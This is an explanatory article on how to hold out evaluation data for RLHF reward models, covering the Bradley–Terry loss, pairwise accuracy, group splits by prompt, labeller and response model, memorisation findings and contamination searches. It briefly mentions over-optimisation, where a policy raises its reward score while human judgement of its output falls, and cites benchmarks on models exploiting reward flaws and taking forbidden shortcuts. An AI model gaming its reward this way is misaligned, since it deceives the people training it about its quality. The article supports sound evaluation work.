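# Holding out evaluation data for reward models: how to measure whether a learned preference model generalises

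## Reward models, human comparisons and what a held-out score claims

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response to it and returns a number that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers of AI assistants use reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive. People can compare tens or hundreds of thousands of responses, but training an assistant may require scores for far more. The reward model learns from people's judgements and then scores responses that nobody has judged.

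Most reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which shapes a language model's behaviour with human preferences. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the process into three steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects human preferences and trains a reward model on them, and finally runs an optimisation algorithm that adjusts the language model until its responses score highly. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this process at OpenAI to produce summaries of Reddit posts. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, but the method for training reward models has changed little.

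Using a reward model relies on extrapolating from responses people have judged to responses they haven't. To check this, an evaluator keeps some human judgements out of training and counts how often the reward model agrees with them. The count is easy to make but harder to interpret, because what it is evidence for depends on which judgements the evaluator held out.

### How people supply the comparisons

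In a comparison, a labeller reads a prompt and two responses and decides which response is better. Many labelling screens use a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and a scale with an even number of points does not allow a tie. Lambert notes that developers usually discard the grades before training and keep only the winner.

For each Reddit post, Stiennon and colleagues collected summaries from the language model they were training, its starting version, several baselines and the person who wrote the post. They sent pairs of these summaries in batches to hired labellers. Commercial projects often buy comparisons from a data vendor, whose workers follow long written instructions. Some projects ask labellers to rank more than two responses at once. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, all correlated because they share a prompt. This correlation matters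 a good deal when splitting the data.

A comparison records which response somebody preferred, not which response is correct. Both may be wrong, one less so than the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that labellers work to instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure, that two reasonable labellers may disagree, and that a labeller may reward a confident tone in a false answer. A reward model that agrees perfectly with its labellers has therefore learnt their mistakes too.

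For training, a comparison needs only the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y^+$ and the rejected response $y^-$. An evaluator should also insist on an identifier for the labeller, the name of the response model (the language model that wrote each response) and the date. Without these fields, nobody can later identify unfamiliar labellers or response models and build a test set from them.

### From comparisons to scores

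To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small output layer that produces one number, the score $r(x, y)$, where the original produced a prediction of the next word. They then need a rule that connects scores to human choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ at

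$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any gap between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1, with a gap of zero giving one half. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the choices that labellers actually made as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all training comparisons of the loss

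$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

In an invented example, the prompt asks why bread goes stale, the reward model scores response A at 1.8 and response B at 0.6, and the labeller preferred A. The gap is 1.2, so the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of $\sigma(1.2) \approx 0.77$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.77 \approx 0.26$. If the labeller had preferred B, the gap would be −1.2, the probability 0.23 and the loss about 1.46. Under this loss, training pushes on the gap in proportion to one minus the probability of the labeller's choice, which is 0.23 when the scores agree with the labeller and 0.77 when they do not.

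Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, because 11.8 minus 10.6 is still 1.2. The same holds if the reward model adds a different constant for every prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A score of 1.8 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the comparisons don't show that a response scoring 1.8 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 0.9 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, concludes that evaluators should judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration (whether responses it gives a 77% chance of being preferred are preferred about 77% of the time) and the results of using it, rather than treat its scores as amounts of quality.

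### Optimising a policy against the scores

The policy is the language model that a developer trains or selects to score highly on the reward model. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, over many batches of prompts. Best-of-N sampling uses the language model without further training. The model generates N responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

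Stiennon and colleagues did not let the policy chase the score alone. They optimised

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the response, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose response A above has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The penalty is $0.1 \times \ln 20 \approx 0.3$, and the reward falls from 1.8 to 1.5. One purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy's outputs close to the kind of response that the reward model saw in training. The worry behind it is over-optimisation, where the reward keeps rising while human judgement of the output falls.

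### Pairwise accuracy

The usual held-out score is pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that the human preferred. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define it for a set $S$ of comparisons as

$$\mathrm{acc}_S(r) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in S}\Big(\mathbf{1}\big[r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\big[r(x,y^+) = r(x,y^-)\big]\Big),$$

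where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The bread pair contributes 1 if the labeller preferred A and 0 if the labeller preferred B. Had the reward model given both responses 1.8, the pair would contribute one half either way. A set of four comparisons with two agreements, one disagreement and one tie comes out at 2.5 / 4, or 62.5%.

A reward model that gives every response the same score is useless, so its accuracy should be the same as tossing a coin. Half credit for ties gives it that accuracy, 50%. It would get 0% if ties counted as failures and 100% if they counted as successes.

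Unlike the loss, accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores. A pair the reward model ranks correctly by 0.01 counts as much as one it ranks correctly by 5. This makes accuracy easier to explain but discards information that affects the policy, because the optimisation algorithm uses the scores themselves.

### Training, validation and test sets

Computing this formula on the comparisons that trained the reward model would reveal little about whether it generalises, because a large language model has ample capacity to memorise which response won for a particular prompt without learning why. *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, gives the simplest case of this old statistical problem: a straight-line fit can never do worse on its training data than a constant, even when the data are pure noise, because a constant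 is just a flat line. More flexible models tend to fit their training data better whether or not they have found a real pattern.

Reward models seem especially prone to memorising their training data. *Command A* (2025) reports heavy memorisation and a collapse in performance on a second pass over the same data. A single pass is common practice, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports settling on one after trying longer schedules for a reward model trained on human preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. One pass limits memorisation, but the training comparisons still aren't a fair test because training has adjusted the reward model to every one of them.

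Evaluators divide the data into three sets. They fit the reward model on the training set, use the validation set to make development choices, such as the learning rate, the size of the underlying language model or when to stop training, and compute the final score on the test set. They keep the validation and test sets separate, even though the reward model trains on neither, because the validation set has already influenced those choices.

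Validation and test sets should be separate because choosing between models is a kind of fitting. Any set a developer has used to choose between variants is a validation set, even if it is labelled a test set. If twenty variants of a reward model would each score exactly 70% on unlimited comparisons, luck will typically move each score by about two percentage points on a validation set of 500. If their errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score around 74%, and the extra four points will be luck. The University of Edinburgh notes describe an entrant in a prediction contest who reached second place on the public leaderboard through repeated small adjustments, then fell below one of the supplied baselines when the organisers re-ranked everyone on fresh data. Course material from UMass Amherst recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

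A reward model with a large gap between training and validation accuracy can still be the better choice, because only validation accuracy estimates performance on new comparisons. For example, a variant that scores 95% in training and 73% in validation is probably better than one that scores 74% in training and 71% in validation.

### Six claims that a score may have to support

Suppose the test set was not used until the final evaluation, and the reward model's accuracy on it is 74%. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) name three conditions for taking a held-out score at face value: the test data are independent of the model, the test items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. If these hold, the 74% estimates the model's accuracy on further draws from that distribution. Any stronger conclusion needs extra assumptions and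 evidence for them. They argue that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted rather than of the test, so the same 74% can be good evidence for one conclusion and worthless for another.

The distribution for a reward model is a mixture of prompts, labellers and response models. A test set may hold some of these fixed even though the developer's claim implicitly covers variation in them. The claims people want to make can be ordered roughly from weak to strong.

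1. *New comparisons on known prompts.* The test pairs are new, but their prompts occur in training, and the same labellers and response models supplied both sets. A good score shows that the reward model has learnt more than the exact pairs it trained on.

2. *New prompts.* No prompt in the test set occurs in training. Most developers need at least this much, since users will ask things that nobody collected. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a public test of reward models, consists mostly of unseen prompts written by people.

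3. *New labellers.* People who contributed nothing to training judge the test pairs, though the developer may have recruited them in the same way and given them the same instructions. Without them, an evaluator cannot separate what labellers of this kind prefer from the habits of the particular forty people who did the work.

4. *A wider population.* Here the reward model has to represent a target population, say all adult users of an assistant, most of whom would never take labelling work. A larger labeller pool does not settle the matter. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the point that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral human preference; it yields a single score that depends on whom the developer sampled and on how the loss combines their choices. The test needs judgements from a sample of the target population.

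5. *New response models.* Language models absent from the training data wrote the test responses. They may differ from the familiar ones in length, layout and tone, and a reward model that has come to rely on such surface features can go wrong when the features change.

6. *Responses optimised against the reward model.* The policy wrote these responses after training to score highly, or the developer picked them because they did. Optimisation seeks out high scores, including the undeserved ones, so the reward model's errors no longer fall at random. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) observes that during RLHF the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs, which means that accuracy on other models' responses may mislead. People have to compare the policy's own responses.

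The order is only approximate. A reward model could generalise well to new response models but badly to new labellers, and one that meets a claim further down the list may not meet those above it. Actual use also tends to change several things at once. A deployed assistant uses an optimised policy to answer new prompts for people who never labelled anything.

Each claim therefore needs its own held-out data, because the average over a mixed test set can hide a failure on one part of it. Suppose 95% of the test comparisons involve familiar response models and the reward model gets 75% of those right, but it gets only 50% right on the remaining 5%, which come from a new response model. Its overall accuracy is still 73.75%. An evaluator can often build test sets for new comparisons, new prompts, new labellers and new response models from existing data, provided that somebody kept the identifiers.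 Testing on a wider population usually requires recruiting people whom the original project did not reach. Testing on optimised responses always requires new data, because those responses do not exist until somebody has trained the reward model and optimised a policy against it.

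## Choosing what to keep out of training: comparisons, prompts, labellers or response models

Setting aside a random tenth of the comparisons is a sound way to hold out data only if the comparisons are unrelated. When a labeller ranks several responses to one prompt, the ranking produces several related comparisons, and a random split puts some of them in training and others in the test set. The test set can then support at most the weakest claim, that the model generalises to new comparisons on known prompts, and sometimes it can't support that claim either.

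### How a random split gives answers away

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts with four ranked responses each. Each ranking yields six pairwise comparisons, so the dataset has 6,000. A random 90/10 split puts about 5,400 in the training set and 600 in the test set. The prompt in a test comparison is absent from the training set only if its other five comparisons are also in the test set, which has a probability of about $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. In practice, every test prompt also appears in training, usually along with both responses from the test pair.

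Training comparisons also imply the answers to many test comparisons. Suppose training contains A over B and B over C, and the test comparison is A against C. By transitivity, the answer is A. A reward model that has fitted both training comparisons will get this right, because it gives each response a single number, and if $r(A) > r(B)$ and $r(B) > r(C)$, then $r(A) > r(C)$.

The chance that both of the needed comparisons are in training is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The same goes for B against D. A against D can follow through B, through C or through both, which raises the chance to about 0.97. The three pairs of neighbours in the ranking (A–B, B–C and C–D) never follow, because no response lies between them. The average over the six is

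$$\frac{0.81 + 0.81 + 0.97 + 0 + 0 + 0}{6} \approx 0.43,$$

so about 43% of the test answers, or 259 of the 600, follow from the training data. If a prompt's other five comparisons are all in training, the share is exactly half.

Suppose a reward model has memorised its training comparisons perfectly but learnt nothing about what makes a response good. It would answer 43% of the test comparisons correctly from memory and about half of the remaining 57% by luck, for a score of roughly 72%. A developer could easily mistake that score for evidence that the model generalises. On 600 comparisons from 100 prompts that never appeared in training, the same model would score about 50%.

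Longer rankings make this worse. A ranking of $K$ responses gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, $K-1$ of them between neighbours in the ranking. The results of the other pairs can be inferred from the rest, and these pairs make up $1 - 2/K$ of the total, or 78% for nine responses.

Datasets with only two responses per prompt can't leak through transitivity, but they can leak in other ways. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects one such leak in an earlier version of the same preprint. Kirin used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people chose between two final replies to the same conversation. He trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a frozen language model's internal states, to pick the preferred reply. The first version turned each pair into two mirror-image records and split the records at random, so one could be in the training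 set and the other in the test set. The probe scored 84.5%. When Kirin kept both records on the same side of the split, it scored 61.5%.

A second probe, which judged one reply at a time, scored 21.75% in the first version, far below chance. For 74% of its test replies, the other reply in the pair was in training with the opposite label, and the probe tended to copy that label. A leak can push a score down as well as up. These are small probes in a single-author preprint, and Kirin also changed the amount of data between versions, so the 23-point fall does not isolate the effect of the split. It does show that a leak can change a score by more than most reported differences between reward models.

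### InstructGPT's rankings and customers

OpenAI ran into the problem of related comparisons while building InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. To collect comparisons quickly, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons. When they shuffled all of these into one training set, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data.

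A single pass normally limits memorisation, but this one repeated the same responses. Each response in a ranking of $K$ occurs in $K-1$ comparisons, so with nine responses training adjusts the model to the same text eight times per pass. Ouyang and colleagues fixed this by treating all the comparisons from one prompt as a single batch element and averaging the usual loss over them. This stopped the overfitting and improved both accuracy and loss on the validation set. Training also took less compute, because the reward model had to process each response only once. Without the averaging, a ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

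That fix applies only to training, so it would not have solved the problem of a test set that contained the same prompts. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, using the user ID attached to each prompt, so that the validation and test sets contained nothing from customers in the training set. They also removed prompts that shared a long opening passage with another prompt, and kept at most 200 prompts per user. Their main human evaluation of the finished assistant also used only prompts from customers who were not in the training set.

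Splitting by customer is stricter than splitting by prompt, because a customer who is developing a product may send one template hundreds of times with a different name or product description in it. Each version counts as a new prompt, but it tests nothing new in a model already trained on two hundred others. The judgements came from about 40 contractors rather than the customers, so it took separate experiments with other labellers to find out whether the reward model had merely learnt the contractors' habits.

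### Making a group split

The alternative to shuffling is a group split, which keeps all data sharing a prompt, user, labeller or response model together in either the training set or the evaluation set. The choice of group depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Showing that the reward model generalises to new prompts requires holding out whole prompts, with every ranking and label attached to them, while showing that it generalises to new labellers requires holding out all the data from some labellers. Even for the weakest claim, that it generalises to new comparisons on known prompts, all copies of a pair should stay together, including copies with the two responses in reverse order.

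The next step is to link records that belong together, which is easy when their prompts are identical. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting when models exploit flaws in their reward, draws on sources that use one prompt for both an exploitative and an honest response, so a random split could have put the same prompt in both training and test data. To prevent this, *RH-Detect* grouped records by a hash of the prompt, which is a random-looking number computed from the text. Identical texts always get the same hash, but changing a single comma changes it completely, so this method catches only exact copies.

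Splitting the data by a hash of the prompt can separate turns of the same conversation. The prompt for the third turn includes the first two turns, so its hash differs from that of the second turn's prompt. In many datasets, the conversation also continues from the response the person chose. If turn three is in the training set and turn two is held out, the training data then contains the response that won the held-out comparison. Evaluators should use a conversation identifier to keep all turns of a conversation in the same split.

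Near-duplicate prompts need linking too. "Write a poem about autumn" and "please write me an autumn poem" are different texts but the same request. Biologists have a comparable problem with related sequences. In *Refnd* (2026), the predictions of a linear model and a small neural network correlated with the true values at 0.599 and 0.664 under a random split. In one representative random split, the correlations for test sequences with no close relative in training were only 0.448 and 0.498. The neural network's lead also shrank from 0.065 to 0.022 under a stricter split, which suggests that part of its advantage came from leakage between training and test data. If preference data behave similarly, a leaky test set will inflate the scores of all reward models, but most of all those that memorise best, and a developer may pick the wrong one.

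If prompt 1 resembles prompt 2 and prompt 2 resembles prompt 3, all three go in one group, even if 1 and 3 look quite different. A loose definition of resemblance can therefore put most of the dataset in one group, leaving too little to split, while a strict one leaves some near-duplicates on both sides of the split. In *Refnd*, a standard clustering tool did not fully enforce its own similarity threshold, so searching for close matches across the split afterwards is worthwhile.

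The evaluator then assigns whole groups to training, validation or test. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends doing this with a hash of the unit's identifier and warns against a shuffle with a fixed random seed. For example, the evaluator could divide the hash of each prompt's ID by ten and send remainder 0 to the test set, remainder 1 to validation and the rest to training. Existing prompts then keep their assignments when new ones arrive. With a seeded shuffle, adding data changes the order, so last month's test prompts can end up in this month's training set without anyone noticing. Chained groups remain difficult even with hashing, because a new prompt may resemble one prompt in training and another in the test set. It is safest to discard such a prompt.

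Randomly assigning groups gives a less even split than randomly assigning comparisons. If one customer wrote 5% of all prompts and nearly all of them concern tax law, the test set will contain either a great deal of tax law or almost none. Capping the number of prompts per user helps, as does assigning groups separately within each broad topic. Before training anything, the evaluator should compare the training and test sets on topic, length, language, response models and the labels themselves (such as how often the first response wins and how often the labeller saw only a slight difference). If the sets differ badly, the evaluator can redraw the split, provided nobody has seen a score yet, because redrawing after seeing scores is a form of tuning on the test set.

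The order of the responses matters for any model that reads both together. One such model, from Kirin, scored 94.9% when the preferred reply always came first and 19.2% when it always came second, because it had mostly learnt to favour the first position. A reward model that scores one response at a time can't have this bias.

Balance and leakage need separate checks because fixing one does not fix the other. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* describes a collection of homepages in which balancing the topics did not remove a leak between related snapshots of pages. The check for leakage is to count the groups that have records on both sides of the split, and that count must be zero.

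### Splitting by date

Another option is to train on data collected before a certain date and test on data collected later. This resembles actual use, where a reward model scores responses written after its training data was collected, and it requires only a timestamp for each comparison. But the later data may differ in several ways at once, with new prompts, new response models, new labellers and revised instructions, so if accuracy falls, the evaluator can't tell which change caused it.

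Splitting by date does not by itself keep related records apart. A customer who sent a template in March will probably send it again in April. The evaluator still has to remove later records that share a prompt, conversation or user with earlier ones, depending on which the claim requires. If the claim is about how well the reward model will serve its existing users next month, the evaluator should remove only the repeated prompts and keep the users.

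### Crossing prompts with labellers

Testing whether a reward model generalises to new prompts and new labellers together requires held-out data that shares neither with the training data. In most datasets, grouping all records linked by a shared prompt or labeller and holding out whole groups doesn't work. If labellers 1 and 2 share one prompt, and labellers 2 and 3 share another, all three end up in the same group, and further overlaps soon add all the other labellers.

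A crossed design avoids the problem. The evaluator chooses some prompts and, independently, some labellers to hold out, and sorts the comparisons into four cells. With a fifth of each held out, and labellers spread evenly over prompts, the cells have these shares of the data:

| | Known labellers | New labellers |
|---|---|---|
| Known prompts | 64% (training, with some kept back for testing) | 16% (test) |
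| New prompts | 16% (test) | 4% (test) |

In an invented example, a reward model scores 76% on held-out comparisons where the prompts and labellers are both known, 72% on new prompts from known labellers, 73% on known prompts from new labellers, and 64% where both are new. New prompts lower the score by four points and new labellers by three. If the two effects added up, the score with both new would be 69%, so the remaining five-point drop may reflect a weakness that appears only when both change. But only 400 of the 10,000 comparisons combine a new prompt with a new labeller, so chance could account for much of that gap.

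If the cell with known prompts and new labellers contains response pairs that other people labelled in training, the reward model can score well because it has memorised those labels, and the result mostly measures how often the new labellers agree with the old ones. Using different pairs of responses to the same prompts removes the exact repeats, but the model can still infer some answers by transitivity. For example, if the training labels prefer A to B and B to C, it can infer that A is preferred to C.

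Crossed designs need data in which several people judged the same material. MultiPref, a public preference dataset, is suitable because it has 227 labellers, 5,323 prompts and four labels for every pair, according to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025). If each pair's four labellers were drawn at random, holding out a fifth of the labellers would give 59% of pairs at least one label from a held-out labeller. Kaufmann and colleagues also trained and tested on 30 different splits of the data and averaged the results. They were testing a training method rather than a crossed design, but averaging over splits is useful here too, since a single draw of 45 labellers may happen to contain people who agree with other labellers unusually often.

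*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested personalised reward models, which adjust their scores to each user, on 1,000 known and 1,000 new users with the same 1,000 new prompts. Because the prompts were identical, any difference between the groups must come from the users or from how much data the models had on them. When the users were moderately diverse, the standard Bradley–Terry model, which gives everyone the same scores, got 87.8% on known users and 87.2% on new ones, while a personalised method called VPL fell from 93.9% to 84.1%. Bose and colleagues simulated these users by mixing the scores of ten existing reward models, so the results are better evidence of what the design can detect than of how real people differ.

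They also used data from real people in PRISM, a public dataset in which about 1,500 participants talked to 21 language models and rated the responses. The Bradley–Terry model scored 64.0% on known users and 61.0% on new ones, while PAL, another personalised method, scored 70.8% and 59.0%. Their own method scored 71.0% on both. An evaluator who tested only known users would have preferred PAL to Bradley–Terry by nearly seven points, although PAL was two points worse on new users. Each new user still supplied about four comparisons for the personalised methods to adapt to, so the test did not cover users with no preference data.

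### What reward models memorise about users and response models

Training and test sets that have no prompts or users in common can still share shortcuts. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for these in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* by asking what a reward model learns from a particular comparison that it could not have learned from the others.

Verhoeven and colleagues used two datasets. From PRISM, they took about 57,900 comparisons by 1,400 users, who rated every response from 1 to 100. On the first turn of a PRISM conversation, the user sees up to four responses from a pool of 21 models, and the winning model then writes all the responses in later turns. From Community Alignment, they took an English-language subset with 137,000 comparisons by about 770 users in India and the United States. These users chose the best of four responses, all from one language model.

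For each comparison, they wanted the probability $p$ that the reward model gives to the human's choice under two conditions. Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, is the difference:

$$\mathrm{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[p \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p \mid \text{pair held out}\big].$$

If reward models give the right choice in a pair an average probability of 0.95 when trained on that pair and 0.35 when not, the measure is the difference, 0.60. The models have had to memorise the pair. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.92, the measure is only 0.03, because the models can predict the right choice from general patterns.

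Computing memorisation exactly would mean retraining the reward model for every comparison, which is impractical. Verhoeven and colleagues instead trained the same model on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset, with each comparison included in 20 subsets and left out of five. They left out whole users so that the model could not infer a person's missing choices from their other choices. They also searched for an arrangement in which no two users were left out together more than three times out of five, because the effects of leaving out two users are hard to separate if they are usually left out together. They then trained a second model to predict the memorisation figures from features of each pair, such as length, tone, the user's background and the response model, and measured how much each feature contributed.

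Most comparisons turned out to need little memorising. The reward models got them right either way. The exceptions led to three findings.

The first concerns comparisons where the user strongly preferred one response. When the preference margin was larger, the reward model did much better on pairs in training but only a little better on held-out pairs. This is surprising, since one might expect the model to handle clear preferences by general rules and memorise the close calls. Verhoeven and colleagues think the model lowers its training loss by widening the score gap on comparisons it already ranks correctly. In PRISM, the training loss partly causes this pattern, because they had included the size of users' preferences in it. The pattern also appears in Community Alignment, where they had not done so, but they had to estimate those margins from prompts that several users happened to share.

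The second finding matters most for splitting data. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model had written the responses. The reward model did not have this information as input, so it must have picked it up from the style of the text. It learnt which models people tend to like, applied that to unseen pairs, and memorised the cases where a usually unpopular model won. Community Alignment has only one response model, which rules out this shortcut, and there the reward models did markedly worse on held-out comparisons from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or topics. Unlike other users, nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

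The third finding is that reward models apply simple rules too broadly. On unseen pairs they favoured longer responses and responses that complied with the request, and they had to memorise the exceptions, such as a pair in which the preferred response was a single word.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain, partly because each held-out average rests on only five training runs. Verhoeven and colleagues also trained for three passes over the data, although accuracy was highest after one and then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The extra passes probably caused more memorisation than a normal training run would. On the other hand, they used a small model with 1 billion parameters and adjusted only about 2% of them, which earlier studies suggest reduces memorisation. A partial repeat on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results.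 The links between features and memorisation are correlations, and the model used to find them was evaluated on an ordinary split by pair, so shared prompts and users may have inflated its accuracy.

But the second finding is hard to explain away, and it exposes a weakness in splitting by user. A test set of new PRISM users still contains responses from the same 21 language models, so a reward model that has learnt to recognise popular models will do well on it. Likewise, a random split of Community Alignment users puts members of both recruitment waves in both the training and test sets. Verhoeven and colleagues advise holding out particular groups of users or particular response models. Their experiment held out individual users, so it doesn't show how far scores would fall under this stricter test. Splits by date also need care, because a cut-off between the two waves in Community Alignment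 would in effect have been a split by education.

### The cost in data

Because every comparison has two responses, grouping comparisons that share a response model would put nearly all of them in one group. To hold out response models, the evaluator has to choose specific models and remove from training every comparison that includes one of them. If pairs were drawn evenly from 21 models, holding out two would remove about 19% of the comparisons. Nearly all of these would pair a held-out model with one that remains in training. Only about 0.5% of the whole dataset would compare the two held-out models with each other.

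A split by prompt leaves as much training data as a random split, but its test set covers fewer prompts. In the example of 1,000 prompts, the random split draws its 600 test comparisons from about 470 prompts, and the split by prompt draws them from 100. Holding out labellers and response models as well shrinks the training set, because the fractions kept multiply. Holding out a tenth of the prompts, a tenth of the labellers and two of the 21 response models leaves about $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.81 \approx 66\%$ of the comparisons for training. Bose and colleagues trained the shared part of their model on only about a quarter of the PRISM data, using half of the users and half of those users' conversations.

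Tests on individual users often exclude people before the data are split, because someone with only three comparisons is hard to evaluate. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summary data and kept only people with at least 50 annotations. This left 40 people with about 3,750 comparisons each. That is plenty of data, but it comes only from the people who labelled the most.

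Rotating the held-out groups recovers some of the loss. The evaluator holds out one set of groups, trains on the rest and tests on the held-out set, then repeats this with another set until every group has been used for testing. This requires training several reward models. *RH-Detect* does this with its data sources in six rotations. Many developers also train a final reward model on all the data, including the test set, once testing is over. That is reasonable if they need the data, but the published score then comes from an earlier model, and no unseen comparisons remain for testing the final one.

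## Finding and removing test data that has leaked into training

A group split separates only the records that an evaluator can link. It does not prevent leakage when the training set includes preference data that somebody else collected, or when the test set is a public benchmark, because the same prompt may have reached both sets by different paths. Contamination is overlap between training and test data that lets a model score well without generalising. Its effect depends on what overlaps. If a whole comparison appears in training with its label, the reward model can memorise the answer. If only the prompt appears, with different responses, the model has no answer to memorise, and the effect on its score may be small or even negative.

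### How test prompts reach the training data

Benchmarks and training sets often draw on the same public prompts. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built RewardBench, the first widely used public test of reward models, mostly from prompts in existing evaluation sets, including AlpacaEval, MT Bench, LLMBar and XSTest. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out that LLMBar itself contains prompts derived from widely used training datasets such as Alpaca. A developer can therefore train on a RewardBench prompt without downloading the benchmark.

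Merging datasets makes leakage worse. Preference 700K, a popular public mixture, combines eight sources, so a developer who trains on it inherits the test-data overlaps of all eight.

Test data can also leak into training through synthetic data, and these leaks are harder to trace. The Magpie method produces prompts by giving a language model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, so that the model writes the message itself. If the model memorised benchmark prompts during training, it may reproduce some of them as supposedly new prompts. Datasets derived from a benchmark can also carry its content without repeating its wording. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take forbidden shortcuts, cites work showing that string matching misses both such data and plain paraphrases. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) reduced the risk of leakage for its own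 reward-model benchmark by drawing on the validation sets of existing datasets, which developers usually leave out of training.

Finally, every reward model starts from a language model trained on a large part of the public web, possibly including the benchmark and its labels. The developer of the reward model usually has no access to that text, so they can't search it for test data.

### Searching for shared prompts

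Evaluators usually start with a strict definition of a match and then loosen it. They first remove differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing from all prompts, then look for exact matches. This is fast and seldom flags two different requests as the same, but it misses any copy in which even one word has changed.

The next step is to look for n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words or word fragments (tokens), that appear in both the test and training data. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses runs of eight tokens. It counts a token in a test prompt as matched if the token lies in an 8-gram that also occurs in a given training prompt. The two prompts overlap if more than 50% of the test prompt's tokens match that training prompt. *Tulu 3* treats a training dataset as contaminated if more than 2% of any benchmark's prompts overlap with it.

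The loosest search uses embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings $a$ and $b$,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert},$$

is 1 when the directions are identical and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *ROUTELLM*, used this method on a system that learns from human votes which of two language models should answer a query. They embedded all their training and evaluation data, searched the training data for neighbours of each evaluation example, and discarded every example with a neighbour at 0.95 or above.

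Suppose the training set contains the prompt "Answer the following question in no more than three sentences: why does bread go stale?" The table compares this prompt with three possible test prompts. It counts words rather than tokens for simplicity, and the similarity scores are made up.

| Test prompt | Same request? | Exact match | Words in shared 8-grams | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In three sentences or fewer, explain what makes bread go stale. | Yes | No | 0% | 0.91 |
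| Answer the following question in no more than three sentences: who wrote *Middlemarch*? | No | No | 77% | 0.80 |
| Answer the following question in no more than three sentences: why does bread go mouldy? | No | No | 93% | 0.93 |

The n-gram search gets all three wrong. It misses the paraphrase, which shares no run of eight words with the original, and flags the *Middlemarch* question because 10 of its 13 words are a stock instruction. The embedding search also misses the paraphrase at a threshold of 0.95. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 would catch it but would also flag the question about mould, and no threshold separates the two. *Tulu 3* reports the same problem with real data: embeddings could not reliably distinguish a paraphrase from a prompt on a similar subject. N-grams were more useful, partly because they caught maths problems in which only the numbers had changed.

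Two refinements reduce the false alarms. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, gives less weight to n-grams that occur in many documents, so stock instructions count for little. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) requires shared n-grams and a shared "anchor", such as a named person, quoted title or source document. Under this rule, *Middlemarch* would not match the bread prompt. The rule removed only 27 of 12,999 training prompts. With either method, somebody still has to read the matches, since the question about mould shares the anchor "bread".

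Short prompts need a separate check. "Name a color of the rainbow", a prompt from *RewardBench 2*, has only six words, so a search for matching runs of eight words would miss it. Searching for the whole prompt inside longer texts would find it, but may also find thousands of harmless documents. *Hubble* (2025), a study of memorisation in language models, dealt with this by dropping short test items that appeared word for word in the training text, rather than removing all the matching training documents.

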